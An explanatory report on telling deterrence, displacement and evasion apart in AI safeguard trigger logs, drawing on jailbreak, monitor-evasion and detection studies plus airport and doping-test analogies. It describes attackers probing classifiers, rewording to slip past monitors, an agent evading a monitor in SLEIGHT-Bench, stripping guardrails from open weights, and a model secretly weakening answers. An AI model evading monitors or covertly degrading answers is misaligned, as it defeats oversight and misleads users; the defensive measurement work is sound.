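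These are individual cases that OpenAI chose to publish, so they can't show how common displacement is. They also leave out people who never came back to ChatGPT after a refusal, because OpenAI had no later requests to examine.

### Models that run without their developer

Displacement is hardest to trace when attackers move to open-weight models, which developers publish as files that anyone with enough computing power can download and run. The developer can't see what people do with the files and can't take them back. Users can remove the guardrails, sometimes within days of release, and share the altered copies. These copies comply with most or all of the requests that the original would refuse, although removing the guardrails can make a model less capable in other ways.

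Hughes and colleagues cite research on child sexual abuse communities whose members retrain models, partly to get around restrictions, so people with a strong motive and some skill do take this route.

The forum users' complaints about offline models date from 2025 or earlier, and the models have improved since. The largest ones need far more computing power than most individuals own, but a company in a permissive country could run an altered copy and sell access to it. As open-weight models get closer to the best closed ones, h in the break-even formula rises towards 1 and less displacement is enough to cancel the gain. A developer whose triggers drop in the weeks after the release of a strong new open-weight model should suspect displacement, especially if the drop is largest in the subjects where the new model is strongest.

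Attackers don't always switch to the obvious alternative. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) describes two groups of accounts that probably originated in China. OpenAI doesn't allow access from China, so both groups used VPNs, which hide a user's location. They could have used Chinese models, but they wrote their posts with ChatGPT. OpenAI says it can't determine why. Convenience, habit and better English are all plausible reasons. Deterrence and displacement both require people to stop using the system, and these groups apparently preferred to put up with the obstacles.

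### Evidence for each reading

Outside the trigger log, the two readings predict different things:

| Where to look | If attackers gave up | If attackers went elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal forums | Less interest in the misuse itself | Interest shifts to other models or older tools |
| Other developers' services | Attempts stay level or fall | Attempts rise soon afterwards |
| Harm in the world | Falls, if AI was contributing much to it | Stays level or rises |
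| Blocked accounts | Owners stop, or carry on with ordinary requests | Owners stop, or carry on with ordinary requests |

Reading forum posts is more useful than counting them, since the count can fall for opposite reasons. Prices also offer some evidence. Hughes and colleagues found a seller who in 2023 charged $1 for a fake nude image of a real person and $40 for 50, and they suggest that the price of such services over time could indicate how well guardrails work. A rising price would suggest that the images had become harder to make while people still wanted them. A falling price is harder to interpret, because either weaker guardrails or weaker demand could cause it.

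Other developers can see whether attempts rise on their own services, but their trigger counts have the same problems. Comparing individual cases works better. If a developer tells its competitors about a banned group's fake law firm or hashtag, they can search their own records for it, and a match would show that the group had moved. This search covers only companies that take part and misses models that people run privately.

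Harm in the world matters most, but national figures are usually too coarse to show whether attackers gave up or went elsewhere. If 1,000 fewer fraud attempts succeed through one AI service, the drop won't be noticeable among millions of fraud reports. Traces of a particular group are more informative. OpenAI was able to connect the campaign against Takaichi to a specific hashtag, and an investigator looking for it in late October could have found it without the user's later request. Rare and severe harms, such as biological attacks, produce too few events to compare.

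Blocked accounts are the easiest evidence for a developer to collect, but they give limited help in telling whether attackers gave up or went elsewhere. Suppose a developer follows 1,000 people after a block or ban. Within a month, 300 try the same thing again, sometimes from a new account, 400 use the service only for ordinary requests, and 300 disappear. The 300 who try again have neither given up nor gone elsewhere, and if that group grows, the safeguard is losing its effect on them. The 300 who disappear could have done either. The 400 who returned to ordinary requests look like the clearest successes, but that group would have included the person who planned the campaign against Takaichi.

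## When does a falling count mean that attackers found a route that triggers nothing?

Attackers can also stay on the same system and learn to make requests that its safeguards don't flag. This evasion lowers the trigger count, as deterrence does, even though misuse may be growing. In the formula N = F + A × d, evasion lowers the detection probability d for attackers who have learned to avoid being flagged and leaves it unchanged for everyone else.

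### A burst, then quiet

People who look for a way past a classifier usually fail many times first, and each failure sets off a trigger. Once they find a route that works, they no longer need to try others, so their part of the log shows a burst of triggers followed by very few.

Suppose one group probes a classifier for two weeks, and the classifier catches 95 per cent of its attempts. In the third week the group finds a route on which the classifier catches only 2 per cent, and it settles at 200 attempts a week. A second group probes just as hard and then gives up.

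| Week | Attempts by the group that succeeds | Its triggers | Its missed attempts | Triggers from the group that gives up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 95 | 5 | 95 |
| 2 | 300 | 285 | 15 | 285 |
| 3 | 200 | 4 | 196 | 0 |
| 4 | 200 | 4 | 196 | 0 |

From the third week on, the two groups differ by four triggers a week. A developer that logs 10,000 triggers a quarter logs about 770 a week, and that number would typically vary by 25 or 30 by chance, so nobody would notice a difference of four.

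A quarterly report makes this worse. If the two weeks of probing fall at the end of a quarter, the successful group adds 380 triggers to that quarter and 52 to the next. The developer's total falls by about 3 per cent, while the number of the group's attempts that the safeguards miss rises from 20 to 2,548. A team that counts triggers by day and by account is much more likely to notice the burst.

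The burst of triggers while attackers search for a jailbreak can be short. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, needed six hours in April 2026 to find a jailbreak of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that worked across many kinds of request. The burst can also be long and lead nowhere. According to CNAS, by January 2026 testers had made 198,000 attempts against one of Anthropic's defences, over more than 1,700 hours, without finding a jailbreak that general. In February 2026, *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, by Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues at the UK institute, reported that developing an automated attack set off many flags. It advised developers to monitor patterns across many requests as well as checking each one.

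A burst of triggers followed by quiet often has a more innocent explanation than attackers finding an undetected route. After a news story about jailbreaks, curious people may spend an evening testing a model's limits and then lose interest. The hijackers who copied D. B. Cooper also came in a burst, and they stopped after every one of them had failed.

### What a block notice teaches

Attackers learn more from a block when they know it happened. Users could always see when Fable 5's cybersecurity and biology classifiers triggered, but Anthropic hid another safeguard at launch and made it visible in June. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that this safeguard applied to requests for help with cutting-edge AI development, such as building systems to train large models. Anthropic estimated that it would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic.

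AI researchers and policy experts protested within hours, some of them calling it sabotage, and Anthropic apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff".

Hidden safeguards make trends in triggers easier to interpret. An attacker who doesn't know which requests set off the classifier has to check the quality of each answer, which slows probing. Attackers who haven't noticed a block have less reason to change their approach, so the count stays closer to the number of attempts. If the successful group in the example had never known when it failed, it might still be producing hundreds of triggers a week.

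But the same secrecy affects harmless users. On a service with 10 million requests a month, 0.03 per cent is 3,000 weakened answers. Because harmless requests are so much more common, many of these could go to people who have done nothing wrong and might rely on them. Visible notices also help developers find false triggers. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* describes how asking Fable 5 "What is protein?" set off a fallback, which the article could report because a notice had disclosed it. By the time the article appeared, the question got a normal answer.

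The secrecy was only partial, since Anthropic had described the practice in the system card, the safety document it published with the model. Attackers who read it would have known to distrust their answers. A developer can also notify users that a safeguard blocked a request without explaining why. An attacker learns less from that than from a notice that identifies the offending passage.

### How often probing works

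Two studies from late 2026 let an automated attacker learn from its failures.

Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, built about 6,200 simulated conversations involving AI agents, which are models that can use tools such as email. They tested how well various monitors, which score how suspicious a conversation is, picked out the harmful ones. In some harmful conversations, the user had split a task into innocent-looking steps. In others, an outsider had hidden a malicious instruction in something the agent read.

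In a smaller experiment, the researchers took 40 conversations of each kind that a monitor had already caught and had a language model reword them. The model got up to five tries per conversation, and after each failure they told it where and why the monitor had flagged the text. A try counted as a success only if the conversation was still harmful.

| Monitor | Split tasks that got past | Hidden instructions that got past |
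|---|---|---|
| Judges the intent of the whole conversation, fixed threshold | 2 of 40 | 5 of 40 |
| Judges the agent's actions, fixed threshold | 0 of 40 | 2 of 40 |
| Judges the agent's actions, threshold set to flag at most 10% of harmless conversations | 1 of 40 | 0 of 40 |

The attacker had far more feedback than a block notice gives, but still rarely succeeded. Attempts after the second gained nothing. Rewording usually left the harm in place but seldom hid that harm from the monitor.

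The experiment favoured the defender in several ways. The attacker could change the wording of a conversation but not the agent's actions, whereas a real attacker can start again with a different approach. The model that did the rewording had also written the original conversations. A result of 0 out of 40 is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 7 per cent. The 10 per cent limit on false triggers is also generous, and a developer with a stricter limit would catch less. Anthropic's classifiers on Fable 5 triggered in under 5 per cent of sessions at launch, and users still complained.

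Pramod and colleagues acknowledge that evasion is far more common in tests where the attacker chooses the actions as well as the words. In one such test, SLEIGHT-Bench, the AI agent is the attacker, and 20 of the 40 attacks evaded a Claude Opus 4.6 monitor in all ten trials. The monitor was limited to flagging 1 per cent of harmless cases.

Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, studied a different task, sorting security alerts in a simulation of a large technology company's network. A language model read each alert and either closed it or passed it to a human analyst. A second model played an attacker who could change some of the alert's text. After each attempt, the attacker saw only the verdict and tried again.

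| Model sorting the alerts | Attacks it closed without any interference | Other attacks it closed after one try | After four tries | After eight tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 flash-lite, a small model | 19 of 46 | 22% of 27 | 37% | 56% |
| Gemini 4 | 4 of 28 | 17% of 24 | 17% | Not tested |

Canale also tried a fixed rule that let the model close an alert only when it was very confident and the estimated risk was not too high. The rule cut the attacker's success rate to 30 per cent after eight tries against the small model and 8 per cent after four tries against Gemini 4.

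The small model called the case malicious after 85 per cent of the attacker's tries, and Gemini 4 did so after 81 per cent. At those rates, an attacker who uses all eight tries sets off six or seven alarms. Canale concludes that probing is noisy and that defenders should treat the noise itself as a warning. But noisy probing can still succeed, since the small model eventually closed more than half of the cases that the attacker worked on.

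In a test of a complete security system, the attacker tried to hide seven attacks and failed each time. Gemini 4 twice closed the alert the attacker had targeted, but both times the same attack had set off another alert that the attacker couldn't influence, which served as a backup. The test covered only seven attacks, the logs were simulated, and the study didn't involve chatbot misuse, so the percentages may not carry over to an AI service.

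What a quiet spell means depends heavily on how good the safeguard is. Suppose 100 groups each probe a few times and then go quiet. If 17 per cent succeed, as with Gemini 4, most of the quiet groups have failed, but if 56 per cent succeed, most have found a route. Even at the lower rate, the 17 successful groups may do more harm afterwards than all 100 did while probing.

### Requests that look harmless one by one

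Some attackers need little probing because most of what they ask for is allowed. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) describes several hacking groups whose accounts the company had banned. The company's models consistently refused plainly malicious requests, but the groups mostly made "otherwise innocuous requests" and probably put the answers to harmful use elsewhere. OpenAI calls this a gray zone and gives examples that could come from anyone, such as requests to translate a text, modify code or create a website.

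One Russian-speaking operator used several accounts to work on the same code across many conversations. The model refused direct requests for malicious software, so the operator asked for components that also had legitimate uses. In a group of Korean-language accounts, each account stuck to a specific job, and many were active in the same narrow periods. Viewed on its own, one of those accounts might have looked like it belonged to a specialist programmer. A trigger log would contain the refused requests but little of the other activity.

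OpenAI says it looks for patterns of behaviour instead of judging single exchanges. Some of the evidence it cites comes from outside its service. For example, members of the Russian-speaking group posted about their activities on Telegram, and someone reportedly used the email address behind another group's ChatGPT account to send phishing messages. Groups that left no such traces may be missing from the report. OpenAI also found no evidence that its models gave these groups new abilities, so the harm from each missed request was probably small.

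A developer can't simply block everything in the gray zone. OpenAI estimates that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as others use it to run them. A classifier that triggered on all requests of both kinds would be wrong up to three-quarters of the time.

*Safeguards Based on Copyable Context Cannot Provide Reliable Safety for LLMs* (2026) gives a mathematical argument that this problem has no complete solution. A safeguard has to decide whether to release an answer before anyone uses it. An intruder can send the same request as a security tester, claim the same job and copy the tester's replies to any follow-up questions. The safeguard then has no basis for treating them differently, so any answer it gives the tester is also available to the intruder.

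The paper's example is a request to analyse a software weakness, with four possible answers. The values below are invented, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Answer | Value to the tester | Value to the intruder |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0 | 0 |
| Advice on fixing the weakness | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Explanation of its cause | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Complete working attack | 1.0 | 0.9 |

The paper defines Γ(q) as the least help an intruder can get if testers must get an average value of at least q. Here Γ(0.5) = 0.1, which the developer achieves by always giving the advice, and Γ(0.8) = 0.4, which it achieves by always giving the explanation. Giving each half the time provides testers with an average of 0.65, so Γ(0.65) = 0.25. Any mixture that helps testers also helps intruders. The paper concludes that a developer can't offer useful capability, reliable safety and open access all at once.

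The proof depends on four assumptions:

- Attackers can copy all the evidence that the safeguard uses.
- Every answer that helps a legitimate user also has some harmful use.
- Attackers know the safeguard's policy when they choose their approach.
- The result describes the worst case, with an attacker who makes the best possible use of all this.

The first assumption fails if the developer asks users for something hard to copy, such as proof that a security firm employs them. Such proof can reduce the help intruders get, as long as it also predicts what people will do with the answer. The fourth assumption also matters, because real attackers often give themselves away by asking for too much. The theorem limits what a developer can guarantee, but a classifier may still catch most attempts in practice.

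For the trigger count, the consequence is that an attacker who copies a harmless user perfectly sets off the classifier exactly as often as a harmless user does. Take the earlier service with 10 million requests a month, 1,000 of them malicious. If all the attackers learned to copy harmless users, the classifier would trigger on only 0.5 per cent of their requests, or 5 of the 1,000:

| | False triggers | Attempts caught | Total triggers | Attempts missed |
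|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 49,995 | 900 | 50,895 | 100 |
| Every attacker leaves | 49,995 | 0 | 49,995 | 0 |
| Every attacker copies harmless users | 49,995 | 5 | 50,000 | 995 |

Complete success and almost complete failure differ by five triggers in 50,000.

A monitor that reads the whole conversation can detect attackers who split up a task. In the main test by Pramod and colleagues, a monitor that saw one message at a time caught 78 per cent of the split tasks, and one that read everything so far caught 96 per cent, with each allowed to flag at most 10 per cent of harmless conversations. This is compatible with the theorem, because the attackers in the benchmark pursued harmful goals openly and did not copy a legitimate user's whole conversation. The benchmark also kept each task within a single conversation, whereas the groups that OpenAI banned spread their work over several conversations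 and accounts.

### The gap that Amazon's researchers reported

Developers sometimes learn about a gap from outside reports. In June 2026, researchers at Amazon found a way past Fable 5's safeguards that led the model to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the vulnerability. Their report prompted the June export controls and the new cybersecurity classifier.

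Anthropic replied that the technique had reached only into the safety margin, exposing low-risk behaviour and none of the dangerous abilities behind it. In its own tests, several less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. If Anthropic is right, the harm per success (h in the break-even formula) was close to what an attacker could have done with another model.

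On 26 June, CNAS called the severity contested. Anthropic had described the evidence it received as only verbal, while the administration said the report came from a "highly credible trusted partner". Anthropic later reviewed the report with Amazon and the government, and says government testers agreed that both the old and new safeguards were extraordinarily strong. This is Anthropic's own account, and the company had a strong interest in getting the model back online. But outsiders can easily check its main claim by running the same requests on the other models.

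If a classifier has a wide safety margin, an attacker who gets slightly past it may reach only harmless requests, so a route that triggers nothing isn't always dangerous. It also matters how many people know the route. Anthropic proposes to rate jailbreaks partly by how easily others could find them, and CNAS recommends something similar. A technique that only one research team knows removes hardly any triggers from the count. If it spreads online, it could remove many in a few days, and that sudden fall would be easier to notice.

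Once a developer has trained a classifier to catch a reported technique, it can run that classifier on stored requests from before the report to see whether anyone else was already using the technique. The developer can't learn this from the original trigger log.

### How much silence proves

Suppose a group probes a classifier and then sets off no triggers for a month. The safety team thinks it equally likely that the group gave up and that it found a route. If the group gave up, silence is certain. If it found a route with detection probability d and made n attempts, the chance of complete silence is (1 − d)ⁿ. After the silent month, the probability that the group found a route is

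(1 − d)ⁿ / (1 + (1 − d)ⁿ)

which gives these results:

| Detection probability on the new route | 10 attempts | 50 attempts | 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 45% | 27% | 2% |
| 0.5% | 49% | 44% | 27% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |

An absence of triggers is good evidence that the group gave up only if the classifier would have caught some of its attempts if the group had continued. If the group would make 200 attempts a month on a route where the classifier catches 2 per cent, a month without triggers almost rules out that it is using that route. If the classifier catches nothing on the route, even a year without triggers is no evidence either way. The team doesn't know the detection rate for a route it hasn't discovered, and seeded tests can measure it only for the kinds of misuse that the team thinks of sending.

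The calculation works only if the team knows which accounts belong to the group. In a count for the whole service, everyone else's triggers hide the drop from one group. The group's count may also have fallen because the group opened new accounts or moved to another model.

Account activity gives some indication of whether attackers have found such a route. A group has to keep sending requests to use one, so if its account goes silent after a burst, the group isn't using a route from that account, though it may be using one from another. An account that stays busy without setting off triggers is harder to judge. Its owner may have dropped the idea and gone back to ordinary work, or may be asking for the same thing in harmless-looking pieces. Staff can read the requests, but that may not settle the question if they look like a translator's or a security tester's.

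## Which other measurements tell the explanations apart?

A developer can estimate how many real attempts it caught by reading a sample of its triggers. To estimate how many it missed, it needs evidence from outside the trigger log. It can send test attempts through its own system, run a second detector, or rescan old traffic with a better classifier. It can also use cases that outsiders report, anonymous surveys, and the time outside experts need to break a safeguard.

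### Seeded tests

The defender can estimate d, the detection probability, by sending a batch of seeded tests from ordinary-looking accounts and counting how many set off the safeguard.

Suppose the safeguard catches 150 of 200 seeded attempts. That gives d = 0.75, with a likely range of about 0.69 to 0.80. If 6,000 of the quarter's triggers came from real attempts, people made about 6,000 / 0.75 = 8,000 attempts, or between 7,500 and 8,700 given the range for d.

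The next quarter, true triggers fall to 3,000 and the developer repeats the test. If the safeguard catches 150 again, the 3,000 triggers imply about 4,000 attempts, half as many as before. If it catches only 75, d is 0.375 and the triggers imply 8,000 attempts, the same as before. Two hundred tests are enough to separate these cases, because a result of 75 gives a likely range for d of only 0.31 to 0.44. They are also enough to show that successful misuse fell in the first case. Even at the least favourable ends of the two likely ranges (0.80 in the first quarter and 0.69 in the second), missed attempts drop from 1,500 to about 1,350. The test can't show whether the missing attackers gave up or moved to another system.

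The main weakness of seeding is that it tests only the kinds of attempt the defender thinks of sending. Suppose half the attackers carry on as before and the other half find a new route on which the classifier catches nothing. The classifier catches 75 per cent of the 4,000 attempts on the old route and none of the 4,000 on the new one, so there are 3,000 true triggers and the true detection rate d is 0.375. But all 200 seeded attempts use the old route, so the classifier still catches 150 of them and the team's estimate of d stays at 0.75. The team concludes that half the attackers gave up, when in fact 5,000 attempts succeeded, up from 2,000. With only the trigger log, the team would have known that it couldn't tell whether attackers had given up or were evading the classifier.

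Adding a few tests of the new route doesn't fully fix this. If 20 of the 200 tests use it, the classifier catches 135 of the other 180 and none of the 20, or 67.5 per cent overall. That is still far too high, because half the real attempts use the new route and only a tenth of the tests do. The developer should calculate d separately for each kind of attempt. Catching 0 out of 20 is a clear warning, but the developer can't convert it into a number of attempts, since there are no caught attempts to scale up.

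A developer therefore needs both a fixed set of tests and a fresh one. Repeating the fixed set shows whether the classifier has got worse at catching what it used to catch. For the fresh set, skilled testers try to get past the current safeguards each quarter, which gives the developer some chance of testing the routes attackers have found. If engineers train the classifier on the fixed set, its score on that set will rise whether or not it catches more real misuse.

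### Covert tests at airport checkpoints

The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens airline passengers, has long experience with seeded tests and their problems. Undercover testers pose as passengers and try to get fake bombs and weapons through its checkpoints. According to officials quoted in *Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports* (Fishel, Thomas and colleagues, ABC News, 2015), screeners failed 67 of 70 such tests.

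That puts d at about 4 per cent, but only for those testers. They knew the screening procedures in detail, and the head of TSA had described such testers to Congress in 2013 as "super terrorists". The figure is of little use for estimating how often screeners catch a passenger who forgot there was a pistol in his bag. An AI developer that used only expert testers could similarly overestimate the total number of attempts. With d at 4.3 per cent, 6,000 caught attempts would imply about 140,000 in total, which is far too high if most of the 6,000 came from careless users whom the classifier nearly always catches.

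Tests can also be too easy. TSA used to rely on airport staff to test their own checkpoints. When a contractor ran the same tests, screeners did worse. GAO reported in 2016 that TSA had judged its earlier pass rates unreliable and probably too high. TSA then sent teams from headquarters to repeat some of the local tests. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2019) compared the two sets of results, using about 12,000 tests from the 2017 fiscal year and 3,600 from the first half of 2018. In each of three half-year periods, the headquarters teams recorded lower detection rates at checkpoints than the local teams, and the gap exceeded TSA's limit. Their results agreed well on checked baggage.

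GAO's investigators saw some likely reasons. At one airport, the official in charge of the local tests stood at the checkpoint during them. At another, a screener said staff often knew a test was under way because the testers always used the same bag. About 80 local teams also made their own fake bombs and bags, and some were easier to detect than others. Meanwhile, TSA was reporting the local figures to the White House budget office every quarter as a measure of performance.

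An inflated d makes misuse look rarer than it is. If local tests put d at 0.75 but the true value is 0.5, then 6,000 true triggers mean 12,000 attempts instead of 8,000. This could happen on an AI service if staff who review accounts recognise seeded attempts by their wording, or because the test accounts all opened in the same week.

A separate TSA office used stricter methods. It tested several checkpoints at once and left after the first round, because word spreads quickly among screeners. Its testers could not return to the same airport within a set period, and it discarded results from screeners who had already faced the same item. It also chose airports at random so the results would apply to airports nationwide.

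TSA's local and headquarters tests also had the coverage problem. The agency's 2016 risk assessment listed 20 ways to attack through the faster lanes for pre-approved travellers, but only one of the 30 scenarios it tested in 2017 used such a lane. Officials chose the scenarios mostly by their own judgement of which procedures screeners tended to get wrong. The test results would have looked the same even if every attacker had moved to the faster lanes.

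GAO's public report omits the detection rates because the government classified them. An AI developer has a similar reason to keep d secret, since publishing it for each kind of misuse would show attackers where detection is weakest. Outsiders then have to trust the developer's figures, unless the developer shares them confidentially with an auditor.

### Two independent detectors

A developer with two detectors that work independently can estimate the number of attempts without writing any tests. The method is capture-recapture, with detectors in place of ecologists' traps. Suppose a classifier that reads each exchange finds 600 real attempts in a month, a separate monitor of account behaviour finds 500, and 300 of those attempts are found by both.

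The classifier found 300 of the monitor's 500, which suggests that it finds 60 per cent of all attempts. Its 600 catches then imply 600 / 0.6 = 1,000 attempts. In general,

estimated attempts = (found by the classifier × found by the monitor) / found by both

The two detectors together found 800 different attempts, so about 200 got past both. With numbers this large, chance alone would move the estimate by only about 50 either way.

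This precision is misleading if there are attempts that neither detector can catch. Suppose there were another 500 of these that month. The classifier still finds 600, the monitor still finds 500, and 300 attempts are still found by both. The estimate is still 1,000, but the true total is 1,500, and 700 attempts got through instead of 200.

The estimate also goes wrong if finding an attempt with one detector makes it more or less likely that the other finds it:

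| Situation | Real attempts | Classifier finds | Monitor finds | Both find | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectors are independent | 1,000 | 600 | 500 | 300 | 1,000 |
| 500 more attempts are invisible to both | 1,500 | 600 | 500 | 300 | 1,000 |
| Both find 90% of the crude half and 10% of the careful half | 1,000 | 500 | 500 | 410 | 610 |
| Each finds 90% of the half that the other mostly misses | 1,000 | 500 | 500 | 90 | 2,778 |

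The third situation is probably the most common, because people who are careless in one way tend to be careless in others. Someone who asks openly for ransomware is also likely to use an account with an obvious history. The fourth could arise if some attackers learn to word requests carefully but reuse suspicious accounts, while others ask openly from clean ones.

Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested how much a second detector adds. He started with 49 harmful inputs that an automated attack had altered until one classifier scored them as safe. A second classifier, which the attack had not targeted, flagged 37 of them, and the other 12 got past both. The best alternative he tried flagged 46. When the attack could see inside two similar classifiers and aimed to fool both, it succeeded on 11 of 20 inputs. People who use a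 commercial AI service can't see inside its classifiers, so this test was harsher than most real conditions. But attempts like the 12 that got past both classifiers in the first test would leave the estimate unchanged.

The two detectors should therefore use different information. In many companies, staff review an account because a classifier has flagged it. Their findings then overlap almost completely with the classifier's, and the estimate is barely higher than the number of attempts the company already knew about. A person who reads randomly chosen requests is a much more independent detector, but misuse is usually too rare for this to work. If 1,000 of a service's 10 million monthly requests are malicious, the reader would find about one malicious request in every 10,000 read.

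### Rescanning stored traffic

Leong points out that a drop in a classifier's accuracy from 95 to 80 per cent is not visible until someone works out the right answers, which may take days or weeks. Running a newer classifier over stored requests, as a delayed second detector, is one way to find some of those answers.

Suppose that a developer caught 6,000 attempts in the first quarter and 3,000 in the second. It then trains a better classifier, which finds 60 per cent of the attempts that the old one missed, and runs it on both quarters. Staff confirm that the new finds are real. The result depends on why the count fell:

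| | Caught at the time | Missed at the time | Found by rescanning | Known attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 6,000 | 2,000 | 1,200 | 7,200 |
| Second quarter, if half the attackers gave up | 3,000 | 1,000 | 600 | 3,600 |
| Second quarter, if half found a route that the old classifier misses | 3,000 | 5,000 | 3,000 | 6,000 |

The developer can see the last two columns but not the column of missed attempts. Known attempts fall by half if attackers gave up and by only 17 per cent if they found a new route. The rescan also gives an upper limit for the old classifier's detection probability. In the first quarter, the classifier caught 6,000 of the 7,200 known attempts, so its detection probability was at most 83 per cent (the true figure was 75).

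The same test fails if the newer classifier also misses the new route. It would then find only 600 extra attempts in the second quarter, all on the old route, which is the same result as if half the attackers had given up. Rescanning therefore works best for a technique that someone has already reported.

Rescanning is possible only if the developer still has the traffic. With its 30-day retention limit for Fable 5, Anthropic could not run a September classifier on June traffic. Keeping all traffic for longer puts users' privacy at greater risk, and keeping a 1 per cent sample would save only about 10 of the 1,000 malicious requests in a month. Rescanning also produces false alerts, probably far more than staff can read, so they will have to estimate the number of real attempts from a sample of the alerts.

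### Cases that outsiders find first

Victims, security companies, journalists and researchers sometimes discover misuse that the developer's safeguards missed, as Amazon's researchers did with the gap in Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page lists outside intelligence partners and open sources among the ways the company finds misuse, along with its own detection tools and enforcement staff, but doesn't break the cases down by source.

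The share of all confirmed cases that outsiders found first can rise because careless users give up, even if no more misuse is getting through. Suppose a developer finds 40 cases itself in one quarter and outsiders find 10, so the outsiders' share is 20 per cent. The next quarter, careless users give up, the developer finds only 20, and outsiders again find 10. The outsiders' share has risen to 33 per cent.

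A better measure is the share of cases reported by outsiders that the safeguards had already flagged. If outsiders report 20 cases and the safeguards had flagged 15 of them, d is about 0.75 for misuse of that kind. If outsiders report another 20 the next quarter and the safeguards had flagged only 6, d has dropped to about 0.3. This is capture-recapture again, with outsiders as the second detector. Outsiders usually notice misuse through the harm it does, so they can report a case even if nobody at the company had imagined the route.

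With 20 cases, the estimates are rough. The likely ranges are 0.53 to 0.89 in the first quarter and 0.15 to 0.52 in the second, so only a large drop would be visible. Reports also arrive late. A fraud that began in March may come to light in August, and until then the first half of the year appears to have had less misuse than it did. The figure also omits misuse that leaves no public trace, which probably includes much of what well-organised groups do.

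### Anonymous surveys and doping tests

Positive doping tests are similar to safeguard triggers. Laboratories analyse several hundred thousand blood and urine samples a year for the World Anti-Doping Agency, and 1 to 2 per cent test positive. Athletes who dope have an incentive to learn what the tests can detect, so the positives alone aren't enough to estimate how common doping is.

Ulrich, Pope and colleagues therefore surveyed 2,167 athletes at two 2011 events, the World Championships in Athletics and the Pan-Arab Games, for *Doping in Two Elite Athletics Competitions Assessed by Randomized-Response Surveys* (2018). Each athlete thought of someone whose date of birth they knew. If that person was born between the 1st and the 10th of a month, the athlete answered whether the birthday fell in the first half of the year. Otherwise, the athlete answered whether they had knowingly doped in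 the past 12 months. Only the athlete knew which question they were answering, so an honest answer carried no risk.

The researchers could still work out the overall rate. Of 1,000 athletes, about a third get the birthday question, and half of those, or 167, say yes. If 457 athletes say yes altogether, the other 290 must come from the 667 or so who got the doping question, or about 43 per cent of that group.

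The survey estimated that 43.6 per cent of athletes at the World Championships and 57.1 per cent at the Pan-Arab Games had doped in the past year. According to the University of Tübingen's *Doping study* (2017), only 0.5 and 3.6 per cent of the biological tests at these events were positive. Dividing one figure by the other doesn't give d, because a test can detect only fairly recent use, while the survey covered a whole year. But a count of positives clearly missed most of the doping that athletes admitted to.

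Outside estimates have their own errors, and this one led to a long dispute. Some athletes at the same events also took a survey that showed them five statements, four about birthdays and one about doping, and asked how many were true. In *Hidden figures*, Petróczi, Cruyff and colleagues (2022) used the answers to estimate much lower doping rates, and calculated that about 32 per cent of respondents at the World Championships had not followed the instructions. In *Assessing the Prevalence of Doping Among Elite Athletes*, Ulrich, Cléret and colleagues (2023) replied that the same method put the use of vitamins and other supplements at 8.6 per cent, while other studies find about 70 per cent. They suspected that athletes adding up the true statements in their heads had undercounted. When they allowed for this, the same answers gave much higher doping rates.

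| Past-year doping, 2011 | World Championships | Pan-Arab Games |
|---|---|---|
| Positive biological tests | 0.5% | 3.6% |
| Survey with a birthday question or a doping question | 43.6% | 57.1% |
| Survey that counts true statements, original analysis | 21.2% | 10.6% |
| Same survey, allowing for undercounting | at least 36.7% | at least 39.9% |

The methods also give different comparisons of the two events. Judging by positive tests, doping was seven times as common at the Pan-Arab Games as at the World Championships. It was 1.3 times as common according to the birthday survey and half as common according to the original analysis of the other survey. A safety team that compared two quarters using two different methods could get the direction of the change wrong.

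The newest pooled estimate of doping is higher than the rate of positive tests, which is about 1 per cent a year, but lower than the highest survey figures. Sagoe, Cruyff and colleagues (2026), in *Doping Prevalence in Sport from Indirect Estimation Models*, combined 34 studies and estimated that 14.1 per cent of competitive athletes in surveys covering several sports had doped in the past year, with a likely range of 8.9 to 21.1 per cent. In the studies that estimated how many people ignored the survey instructions, the average was 29 per cent, and different assumptions about those people lead to very different results.

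A survey with a steady bias could still show a trend if researchers repeated it the same way with similar athletes. Ulrich, Cléret and colleagues say their 2011 figures don't show how common doping is now, and suggest repeating the survey at current competitions.

Surveys suit fairly common behaviour. An AI developer could perhaps use one to find out how many students have a chatbot write their coursework against the rules. For rare misuse, careless answers distort the estimate too much. If 1 per cent of respondents answer the birthday survey at random, they add about half a percentage point to the estimate. If the true rate were 1 user in 10,000, the estimate would be around 50 times too high. Serious criminals are also unlikely to take part. For rare and serious misuse, it would make more sense to ask the people who deal with the consequences. Firms that investigate computer intrusions,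 for example, could record how many of their cases involved an AI model and which one.

### How long experts need to break a safeguard

An expert red team attacks a system with its developer's permission. The time the team needs to get past the safeguards shows how hard it would be for a determined newcomer to do so, whether or not anyone has tried yet.

The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, compared two models released six months apart. The institute's experts took about 40 times as long to find a universal jailbreak (a technique that works across a whole range of harmful requests) for biological misuse on the newer model. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes the increase as going from minutes to several hours. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies, who leads the institute's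 red team, said the older model took about 10 minutes and the newer one more than seven hours. His team has broken every system it has tested.

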